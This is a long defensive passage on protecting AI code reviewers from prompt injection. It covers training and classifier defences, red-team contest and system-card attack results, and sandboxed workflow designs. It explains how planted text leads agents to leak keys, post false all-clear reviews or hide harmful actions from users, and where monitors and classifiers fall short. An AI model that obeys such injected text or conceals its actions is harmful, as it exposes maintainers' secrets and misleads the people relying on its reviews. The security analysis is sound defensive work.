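Most of the attacks described so far fail if the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions. Developers try to prevent it from doing so by marking untrusted text, training the model not to follow instructions in it, or screening it with a second model. Each method makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none protects a reviewer as well as a parameterised query protects a database.

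### Marking, training and screening

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes only the prompt, so the model needs no retraining. The operator's software marks untrusted text, for example by putting delimiters around it or a special character between its words, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat marked text as data. But the model reads that instruction in the same sequence of tokens as the untrusted text, and may still follow a persuasive sentence inside the marks. The software also marks only text it is set up to treat as untrusted, so a harness that loads a stranger's CLAUDE.md as project guidance would leave that file unmarked.

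The instruction hierarchy, described by Wallace and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to rank instructions by their source. The training examples contain conflicting instructions from different sources, and the model learns to put the operator's instructions above the user's and both above text that a tool returns. This makes the model more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee it, and a new kind of attack may still succeed. The ranking also depends on the harness labelling each source correctly. In GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues found that several models ignored hostile text in a description but obeyed an instruction file, which the harness had given the operator's authority.

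StruQ, by Chen and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a parameterised query. It puts the operator's prompt and the untrusted data in separate fields, divided by reserved tokens, and filters those tokens out of the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. It also trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data field, where the correct answer ignores them. This doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions, because the same network reads both fields and only training discourages it from following any in the data.

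SecAlign, also from 2025, instead uses preference training. Each example contains an injected instruction and two possible answers, one that follows the operator and one that follows the attacker. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The model may still follow an injected instruction when the attack looks different from the training examples.

Munir and colleagues point out that marking and training both assume a model can reliably tell instructions from data. They cite research by Zverev and colleagues in which current models could not do this reliably.

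A classifier is a separate check that reads incoming text and flags anything resembling an injected instruction, without changing the reviewing model. This is difficult in code review because honest documentation is also full of instructions, so a classifier strict enough to catch hostile ones written in the same style will flag honest ones too. Anthropic runs such checks, which it calls probes, on the results of Claude's tool calls. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, adds a second classifier that examines what the agent is about to do and blocks actions that seem dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

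### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to count how many of a fixed set of known attacks succeed against it. This usually overstates safety, because the people who built the defence have often seen those attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of twelve published defences, including spotlighting, StruQ and a SecAlign model. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

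Attackers need feedback to adapt, and a public AI code reviewer's comments provide plenty. Attackers can also copy a project's workflow into a private repository and practise there, where the maintainers can't see their attempts. The attackers in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues succeeded this way.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A better test is to offer people money for getting models to follow injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

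Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through a legitimate task. Fifteen involved coding agents, some of them reviewing pull requests, and the attacker could write in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as a comment, a configuration file or a description. The attacker knew which harmful action to bring about and could read the conversation up to that point. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed it. Participants could see a model's response and revise their text as often as they liked, but they didn't know which model they were attacking.

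Of about 272,000 injection attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was 2.5% for coding agents, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 4.8% for agents that use other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents may have done better because their scenarios, which were built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training.

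These rates average over many poor attempts. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (the published results leave out four trial scenarios). For each model, successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas, although some probably reused a working attack with small changes.

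Attacks succeeded against Meta's SecAlign-70B despite the preference training described above. That training did not put it ahead of the Claude and GPT families, which had notably lower attack success rates than the other models. General ability didn't explain the differences well either. A model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attackers' success rate against it (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training recipe matter more.

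The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model therefore probably has a way past most of the others too. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes of wording.

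Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because a real attacker rarely sees the agent's conversation or knows which tools it has. This reasoning applies less to a public project, because anyone can read its workflow file. The contest also required agents to hide the harmful action from the user, which lowers the rates. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but models this resistant hid it in only 24% to 46% of those cases. Concealment may not matter to an attacker who only needs a key to appear in a public comment for a few seconds.

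### Claude Fable 5.1 against a trained attacker

The contest's models are now old. More recent results appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes several injection tests on coding agents. The figures below are for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose card also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

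In one test, Gray Swan replayed a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked on several models. Anthropic's probes were off, but its general misuse classifiers were on. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with fifteen. In the coding scenarios, the chance with fifteen attempts was 0.3%. With the same number of attempts, an attacker had a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and a 24% to 53% chance against most others.

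The other coding tests used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built to learn from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it without further training against newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 scenarios Shade succeeded in at least once.

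| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Earlier Shade, probes on | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

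The two halves of the table differ only in the attacker. Opus 5 stopped 97% of attempts by the earlier Shade but only 9% by the stronger one. Opus 5 also beat Fable 5.1 by a wide margin against the earlier Shade but did worse than it against the stronger one. Even a perfect score can reflect a weak attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no safeguards.

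The probes helped every model in the table. Against Fable 5.1, they cut the success rate of the stronger version of Shade by more than three quarters, but Shade still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In describing how Gray Swan trained Shade, Anthropic mentions earlier models but not the probes, so an attacker who could practise against the probes might do better.

The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's classifier for detecting hacking misuse blocks a request. In the test with the stronger Shade and no probes, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may therefore have made prompt injection more likely to succeed, and an operator who chooses Fable 5.1 can't assume that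 it will be the model reading the pull request. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The 2,826 failures may not accurately measure how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have diverted the more dangerous attacks. A fair test would give both models the same attacks.

Anthropic calls the test with the stronger Shade highly permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. That seems right for a company's private reviewer. The argument is weaker for an open-source project that uses a published workflow and a commercially available model, because an attacker can use the same model to make the 200 attempts in their own setup, where the project wouldn't notice them, though the model's provider might.

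### What a small success rate means over many attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a p = 0.1% chance of success, which is about the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1 on the fixed attacks, the chance that all n = 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one attack past a reviewer that stops 99.9% of them.

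Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against one project and none succeed against nine others. The average success rate is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts on each project, the attacker has almost certainly compromised only the weak one, or 10% of the projects, instead of the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success. The weak project's maintainers probably don't know that it is more vulnerable than the others.

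The results for Fable 5.1 show this pattern. With probes on, 2.05% of the earlier Shade's attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have beaten about 98% of the scenarios, or 39 of the 40, but Shade beat 18. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 on screen-based tasks look similar. Without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6%.

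However, an attacker who studies each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a success rate measured on first attempts can be far too low. Repeating a promising text can also help, because a model doesn't always give the same response twice. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, the attacks didn't always work again, but the success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models.

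The outcomes of attempts against different projects are correlated too. If thousands of projects run the same model in the same workflow, an attack that works on one will probably work on many of the others. The formula suggests that losses occur at a low, steady rate, but there may instead be a long quiet period followed by a great many at once.

Maintainers can also interrupt a series of injection attempts, since a stranger who opens a thousand pull requests will attract attention, but this only limits the attempts they can see.

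### Can developers train it away?

There is good evidence that training helps models resist injected instructions, though it doesn't stop every attack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks they had collected, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks in the contest succeeded far less often against the most resistant models than against the weakest. Resistance depended more on the model's family than on its general ability, which suggests that developers can improve it deliberately. Munir and colleagues also want developers to train models to consider where each piece of text came from.

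Others think a designer should assume that injection will sometimes succeed, whatever the model. David C set out this position for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He doubts that a complete fix will come, so he wants the system around the model to limit the damage. The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter, in a passage Willison (2025) quoted that August: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom work for the companies that train the models, also call for defences in the surrounding system, because one template could beat so many models at once.

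The two sides mostly agree that newer models resist injected instructions better and that no model resists all of them. They disagree about what would count as a solution. Repeatedly halving a model's failure rate would eventually make the harm negligible if failures were random, but attackers look for the inputs that fail, and a single successful text may work on thousands of repositories. A model's success rate covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, whereas a parameterised query protects a database against every possible entry.

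On current evidence, the National Cyber Security Centre's position is the safer one for an operator. Models have improved a good deal since Schneier's 2025 statement, but so have attackers, as the two versions of Shade show. Anthropic keeps adding probes and classifiers around its models, which suggests that training alone hasn't solved the problem. A resistant model is still worth paying for because it stops careless attackers and makes careful ones work harder, but its resistance doesn't justify giving the reviewer a key it doesn't need.

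It is also hard to train a model to resist injections that target the review's verdict. In the competition, the harmful action was always something the user clearly wouldn't want, such as a backdoor in the code, so a model can learn to refuse it no matter who asks. But honest owners also ask for certain kinds of flaws to be left out of a review, so a model can't learn to refuse every such request. Telling an honest request from an attack would require knowing who wrote the file.

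## Limiting what a misled reviewer can do

Even if some injected instructions work, an operator can limit in advance what the reviewer can do after obeying them. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a job that has no access to a key can't leak it, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a guideline for people who design agents. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

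- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A session is the work an agent does with one context window, the text available to the model. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader because it includes actions such as merging code or moving a release tag. The rule therefore covers sabotage too.

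One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. Its designers have to give up the first property, processing untrusted input, so they filter out material from untrusted authors. A reviewer of strangers' code has to read untrusted input, so its designers have to give up access to private data instead.

Microsoft applied the rule to AI workflows on GitHub in 2026, after its researchers found the gap in Claude Code's file reader. Microsoft's version covers only the secrets and systems that an agent can reach through its tools, so a workflow may hold the model's API key if no tool can read it. However, the file-reader attack showed how easily a developer can be wrong about what the tools can read.

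Microsoft also advises operators to give each token only the permissions it needs, use a separate key for each workflow, and set up alerts for calls a workflow has never made. These measures reduce what a stolen key can open and how long a thief can use it unnoticed, but they don't prevent the theft. Microsoft treats a carefully worded system prompt as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks.

Some reviewers seem to need all three properties, such as one that checks a stranger's change against a private library and then comments in public. Meta says such an agent should not run on its own and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. But Meta concedes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background processes, which is how most automated review runs.

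Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. An agent could read untrusted material first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens anything private. A reviewer that did this couldn't post its review, so something else would have to post it without leaking any secrets it contained.

The rule also doesn't protect the reviewer's verdict from prompt injection. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of prompt injection, and the rule doesn't try to prevent those.

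### What each protection costs

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how much each protection in GitInject interfered with useful work. The five harmless review tasks included finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting out-of-date documentation. Of the nine attacks in their suite, four targeted the verdict, four targeted credentials and one ran up the operator's bill.

| Protection | Attacks that worked (of 9) | Useful tasks completed (of 5) | What still worked |
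|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Not storing the repository token | 6 | 5 | Verdict attacks, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Verdict attacks, running up the bill |
| Removing Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 | 4 | Both attacks through the description, running up the bill |
| Running only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this suite |
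| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 | Everything, though the agent can't merge code by itself |
| Cheap combination: no stored token, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 | 4 | The verdict attack through the description, running up the bill |
| Full combination: the cheap one plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this suite |

One line in the workflow stops the token from being stored, and adding it caused no useful task to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this for every repository that uses GitHub's checkout component, with or without an AI agent.

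Restricting tools stopped the thefts that relied on shell commands. It may not stop an attacker who gets the agent to leave a malicious file for a later job to run, and Isbarov and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover this.

Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used instruction files, but it also hides genuine documentation from the reviewer and doesn't remove instructions stored in other formats. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each broke one of the five useful tasks. Combining them also broke only one, so presumably both measures broke the same task. Because only five tasks were tested, a project that uses its reviewer for other work could lose more than the table shows.

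The author filter blocked all nine attacks because they came from people outside the trusted list, and it never starts the reviewer for them. It doesn't make the reviewer harder to mislead, so an instruction file merged earlier would still work, as would an attack from a trusted person's stolen account. A public project that adopts the full combination gets AI reviews of its regular contributors' code but not of strangers' code, which it has the most reason to check.

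Isbarov and colleagues recommend the low-overhead combination of protections as a starting point for projects that want automatic review of outsiders' changes. They describe their figures as coverage of this suite, not a general success rate. An attacker who can read the workflow can see which protections a project uses and pick an attack that avoids them.

The bill is the only problem in the table that an operator can limit with a simple size check. A workflow can refuse to call the model when the input exceeds a set size, but this will also reject some large, legitimate pull requests.

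### Advice and approval

Advisory-only permissions, which let the agent comment but not merge, did not stop any of the attacks in the table. The credential thefts worked because the agent could post the stolen key in a comment, the same channel it uses to give advice. The verdict attacks succeeded once the review failed to mention the flaw.

The restriction ensures that a person makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if someone reads the code. A false all-clear may lead that person to look less closely than they would have without an AI review.

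GitHub can also hold a workflow triggered by an outside contributor until a maintainer approves the run. Until then, the agent doesn't start, so it can't leak a key, post a false review or spend money. But approval doesn't remove malicious instructions from the text or restrict the agent, so an approved run is as exposed as one that needed no approval. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different kind of protection and don't give a success rate for it.

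How much protection is added by requiring a maintainer's approval before the AI reviewer runs depends on what the maintainer notices. Approval works well against a new account that opens fifty pull requests, but poorly against one plausible request with instructions in a comment that the web page doesn't display. It also removes much of the reviewer's appeal, because the review no longer arrives within a minute or two and a person has to do the first inspection, which the tool was meant to do.

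Approval can instead come after the agent has run. According to Rojas, GitHub's Agentic Workflows let an operator require a person's approval before any job that writes to the repository starts. This person judges the agent's proposed output, which is usually shorter than the code change under review. A comment containing a private README, as in GitLost, would probably look odd to them, but a clean review of flawed code would look like any other clean review.

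People who approve many requests also stop reading them. Meta notes that a design that follows the Rule of Two can fail if users blindly confirm a warning. GitHub (2026) has tried to reduce the number of requests in Copilot's command-line tool, its app and the VS Code editor. A language model evaluates each request to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address. Clearly safe requests go ahead and the rest go to the user. This may leave people with more attention for the doubtful requests, but Kellogg's objection to models as security barriers applies, because a model determines which requests reach the user.

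Administrators can also limit who starts a job. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes new controls that separate permission to change a repository from permission to run its workflows. One of them blocks `pull_request_target`, the event that gives a job the project's secrets, by default from 2 November 2026. This default protects operators who don't know that their choice of event matters.

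### Separating reading from acting

With the protections described so far, the same agent still reads hostile text and takes actions. Several designs from 2025 separate these jobs, so that the part of the system that reads hostile text can't take actions.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

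One pattern that suits code review quite well is to give each file to a separate copy of the model. Each copy returns a short result in a restricted form, and another component combines the results. A hostile file can corrupt its own result but not those of other files. However, no copy sees the whole change, so the review could miss a flaw that arises only when two files work together.

For coding agents that rely on outside packages, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a stricter version. A model without tools reads the package and produces a formal list of its functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The main agent receives only that list. This leaves an attacker little room to write a persuasive sentence, but the agent also loses the examples and explanations that a programmer would want.

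*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two models and an interpreter, which runs code step by step. If an operator asks CaMeL to review a pull request and post the findings, the first model sees this request but not the pull request. It writes a short program that fetches the change, calls the second model to read it and return findings, and posts them. The second model has no tools and can only return a value.

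The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks those records against the operator's policy, which might forbid putting text from a private repository in a public comment. A hostile sentence in the change can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing that sentence. It can't make the interpreter ignore the policy either, because the interpreter is conventional software that doesn't follow instructions written in English.

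The second model can still return false findings, and the program will post them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't defend against attacks that only change the content of an answer. CaMeL also works best when the steps are known in advance. A good reviewer often decides which file to open next based on what it has just read, and CaMeL restricts that kind of influence.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

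CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, an older method in which a system labels data and checks the labels whenever the data moves. In *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains how it adapted the method for agents.

Every item and every agent has a secrecy label, whose tags show which private sources are involved, and an integrity label, which shows how far to trust the content. An agent may read an item only if the agent has clearance for all the item's secrecy tags and the item meets the agent's minimum level of trust. It may write only to a place that has clearance for all the agent's secrecy tags and requires no more trust than the agent has.

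If these rules were applied strictly, an agent with clearance for a private repository could not post on a public page, because the page lacks the repository's tag. An agent that accepts strangers' text would have a low trust level, so it could comment on a pull request but not change the main branch. The component that enforces the rules only compares sets of tags, so it is small and injected instructions cannot change its decisions.

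GitHub's Agentic Workflows use part of this system. Operators choose a minimum level on a scale that runs from content from anonymous newcomers to code the project has merged. GitHub then removes anything below that level from the results of the agent's GitHub tools before the model sees them. Maintainers can raise or lower a single comment's rating, even with an emoji reaction.

GitHub Next suggests the highest level, merged code only, for agents that review code. This setting can protect the background material that a reviewer consults, such as old discussions, but a reviewer that applied it to everything would never see the pull request it was supposed to review, because that code has not been merged yet. Private repositories have the opposite problem, because everything in them counts as approved, including text that an employee copied from outside.

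When GitHub Next published its explanation, the system tracked secrecy labels but did not enforce them, so it could not stop leaks between repositories. According to Rojas, the general release in October added isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span repositories.

### How GitHub's Agentic Workflows divide the work

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from a pessimistic assumption. The agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through channels nobody intended, and misuse the ones it has. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the resulting design, which handles a run in stages:

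1. A compiler builds the workflow and, in strict mode, rejects one that would give the agent write permissions.
2. The agent runs with read-only access inside a container, a walled-off part of the runner. A firewall limits which sites it can contact. Separate containers hold the model provider's key and the GitHub token, and make requests for the agent without showing it either one.
3. The agent can't post anything itself. It submits requests, such as a comment it wants to add, and the system stores them until it has finished.
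4. Conventional software checks the stored requests against the operator's limits and removes recognisable credentials. In a separate job without write permission, another model looks for leaks and malicious code.
5. If the checks pass, a final job carries out the requests, using only the permissions they need.

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can by default create at most ten review comments on lines of code. The document also lists an experimental option that lets the agent request a merge after other policy checks pass. If an operator turns it on, a misled reviewer could do much more than comment.

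This is a big improvement on a single job with a key in its environment, but each stage has a weak point. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the runner, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's file system and hides selected folders. That again depends on somebody knowing where the secrets are. The model in stage 4 reads material the attacker may have influenced, so the attacker could mislead it too, but would gain only a "pass".

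The container that holds the model provider's key hides it but still lets the agent use it. GitHub warns that this does not protect against code already running beside the agent. An attacker could therefore spend the operator's money without stealing the key. Default caps limit a run to $10 and a workflow to $50 a day. Once a workflow exceeds its daily cap, GitHub skips the agent, so an attacker who uses up the budget could leave other people's changes unreviewed until the cap resets.

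On the product's front page, GitHub presents its six layers of defence as preventing leaks of private data, but adds in smaller type that custom steps and integrations need separate review. A simpler protection is that workflows triggered by pull requests ignore forks unless the operator allows them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Like GitInject's author filter, this default protects the reviewer by leaving strangers' code unreviewed.

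### What a design can guarantee

These designs are meant to provide a kind of protection called noninterference, which means that changing a system's secret inputs never changes anything an outsider can observe. Goguen and Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982.

For a reviewer, let c be the submitted code, s the secrets that have nothing to do with the review, and R(c, s) everything the attacker can observe. Noninterference requires that

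R(c, s) = R(c, s′)

for every submission c and every pair of possible secrets s and s′. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so for them the two sides are probabilities of each possible output instead of single outputs.

An operator can achieve this without understanding the model. If s never enters the job, the job's output can't depend on it, even when the attacker controls every word the model writes. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way. The guarantee holds only if "everything the attacker can observe" covers every channel. GitHub's design, for example, leaves out side channels, such as how long a job takes.

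The same test shows why the verdict is so hard to protect. Making the verdict immune to hostile code would require R(c, s) = R(c′, s) for any two submissions c and c′. A reviewer that met this condition would be useless because it would give all code the same verdict. A useful review has to depend on the submitted code, which the attacker controls.

A designer can still reduce how much the verdict depends on what the attacker writes. Loading instruction files from the base branch prevents any that the attacker adds from affecting the verdict, and withholding the description does the same for the author's claims about the change. But the reviewer still has to read the code, including names, text strings and logic that an attacker can choose.

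### One review in two jobs

A small public project could apply these ideas by splitting the review into two jobs. In the first, a model reads a stranger's change without access to any secrets. The second job has permission to comment but doesn't run a model.

**The reading job** gets the submitted code, the project's existing code and an instruction file from the base branch. It has no GitHub token, no access to other repositories and no cache that another job will use. Its runner is deleted afterwards.

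The review job should also have no network access, but most operators use a model on someone else's server. An operator could run an open-weight model on the runner instead. Otherwise, a program outside the job's sandbox can hold the provider's key and forward requests only to the model. The program should reject requests that turn on the provider's web-browsing tools, because those would give the job indirect internet access.

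The reading job produces one small file with no free-text fields. It contains a verdict ("no findings", "findings" or "could not review") and up to ten findings. Each finding consists of a file from the list of changed files, a line number, a category of flaw and a severity level.

The posting job runs the project's own copy of a short conventional program, with a token that can only comment on pull requests. If the file is too long or contains any unexpected value, the job rejects it. The job takes the pull request's number from GitHub's event record rather than from the file, so a misled model can't send its comment to a different pull request. Then it fills in standard wording for each category and posts the comment. It never runs anything the reading job produced.

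The fixed format helps limit leaks, but keeping secrets out of the reading job helps more. With 20 changed files, 500 possible lines in each, 30 categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 20 × 500 × 30 × 4 = 1.2 million possible findings, so each finding can carry about 20 bits of information. Ten findings can carry about 200 bits, or about 180 if the posting job sorts them. That is enough to hide a 128-bit key in what looks like an ordinary list of complaints, so it would be a mistake to let a key into the reading job and trust the format to contain it.

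The next table applies this design to the attacks described earlier. Its entries are inferred from how those attacks worked, not from a test of the two jobs.

| Attack | Result | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the GitHub token | Stopped | The reading job has none |
| Stealing the model provider's key | Stopped | The key must stay outside the sandbox |
| Copying files from private repositories | Stopped | The reading job can't open them |
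| Hiding data in links or images | Stopped | The posting job writes all the text |
| Running hostile code during the review | Contained | The sandbox must hold, and the code finds no secrets |
| Poisoning a later release job | Stopped | The jobs must share no cache or stored build results |
| Adding an instruction file | Stopped | The reviewer must load only the base branch's file |
| Misleading the reviewer through the code or its comments | Survives | The reviewer has to read them |
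| Reporting false flaws to waste maintainers' time | Survives | The format allows ten per run |
| Running up the bill | Survives | A spending cap limits the loss |

The design also makes reviews less useful when nobody has misled the model. A maintainer learns that line 212 may have an access-control flaw, but not why the model flagged it. The operator could allow a paragraph of explanation per finding. In a public project this would not expose credentials, because the job still has none, but it would let an attacker write text that appears under the project's name. The posting job could remove links and images, but it couldn't check whether the explanation was true.

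A reviewer that needs a private library can't use this design unchanged, because the reading job would need access to the library and its findings could then leak parts of it. The operator could show the results only to people who are allowed to read the library. That works inside a company, but a public project would have to leave the library out or have a person check each comment.

To guard against attacks on the verdict, the operator can add a check that doesn't interpret natural language. GitHub's system lets operators run conventional scanners such as Semgrep, which search code for known patterns of flaws, alongside the detection model. A comment that calls a line safe has no effect on a rule that checks only the line itself. An attacker can still write a flaw that no rule covers. The operator must also load the scanner's settings from the project, not from the change under review as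 CodeRabbit did with RuboCop. The project also shouldn't count "no findings" as approval, because an attacker would try to produce that result.

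## Leaks that need no attack on the model

Splitting a review into two jobs keeps keys away from a hostile author, but the model's provider still receives the code. A company that reviews private code in the cloud exposes it to the provider on every run, even if every author is honest and the model ignores every injected instruction.

### Where the copies go

When a company uses a commercial reviewer on a private repository, each step of the review can leave a copy of the code. GitHub already has the code. The reviewing company downloads it to its own server and may build a search index so that the model can find related functions. The server then sends parts of the code to a model provider and posts the findings as comments.

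The exact periods below are Anthropic's, from the December 2026 version of its *API and data retention* and its May 2026 data policy for Claude Code.

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Download on the reviewing company's server | That company's staff, anyone who breaks in | Depends on the contract |
| Search index | The same people | Often as long as the repository stays connected |
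| Prompts and answers at the model provider | The provider's authorised staff | Up to 30 days, or two years if an automated check flags them |
| Provider's prompt cache | Normally only the provider's software | Until the cache expires |
| Session saved on the machine that ran Claude Code | Anyone with access to that machine | Up to 30 days by default |
| Session record for the customer's compliance team | The customer's authorised staff | Six years by default |
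| Conversation that a user attaches to a bug report | Anthropic | Five years |
| Review comments | Everyone with access to the repository | Until someone deletes them, and longer in notification emails |

The CodeRabbit flaw showed how much a break-in at the reviewing company could expose. The search index should be protected as carefully as the code, even when it contains only embeddings, lists of numbers that software uses to compare passages by meaning. In 2023 Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short English texts exactly from their embeddings. They didn't test source code, but it may also be recoverable.

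### What the providers promise

API terms apply when software calls a model directly, as most automated reviewers do. The table compares Anthropic's terms from December 2026 with the other companies' terms from late 2025. Providers revise these terms often, so an operator should check the current version before sending code.

| | Anthropic API | OpenAI API | Google's paid Gemini API | GitHub Copilot for businesses |
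|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual retention | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days, to detect abuse | 28 days, but none for chat and completions in a code editor |
| Training on customers' code | Only with permission | Only with permission | No | No |
| Human access | Possible when checking for misuse | Staff and contractors checking for abuse, and staff for support or legal reasons | Staff checking for abuse | Staff, for security, support or legal reasons |
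| Zero retention | With approval, but not for the newest models | With approval | Through Google Cloud, with extra steps | Only in the code editor |

Anthropic's API documentation says that it doesn't retain conversations by default, except with its newest models. But in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete them within 30 days. Because the two accounts differ, an operator should plan for 30 days of retention.

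The newest models are the main obstacle to zero retention. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, wherever a customer buys access. A reviewing company that uses Fable therefore can't promise its customers that nobody stores their code, unless Anthropic has granted an exception. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the data stays with the cloud provider.

Anthropic introduced this rule in June 2026 and revised it on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The revision lets a company keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts about possible misuse go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. OpenAI had introduced a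 similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. A copy of the data still exists under these options, although the customer controls it.

These are all business terms, and a developer who tries out a reviewer with a personal account gets different ones. Anthropic keeps data from consumer accounts for five years if the user allows training, and Google's 2025 terms let it use prompts from the free Gemini API to improve its products.

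### A promise and a technical limit

Zero retention is mainly a contractual promise. The provider's computers still have to process readable code, and the customer can't check that they wrote none of it to disk.

Anthropic's arrangements for different customers show how a technical limit differs from a promise. Its code execution tool keeps data for up to 30 days. If a customer with a zero-retention arrangement uses the tool through the API, the request succeeds, but the arrangement doesn't cover the data. If a customer with the arrangement for American health records does the same, the API returns an error, so that customer doesn't have to rely on every programmer remembering which features store data.

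Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes a separate offer for Claude Code, under which Anthropic's servers disable some features that need to store prompts. The offer doesn't cover sessions under a personal login, but administrators can force developers to log in through the company.

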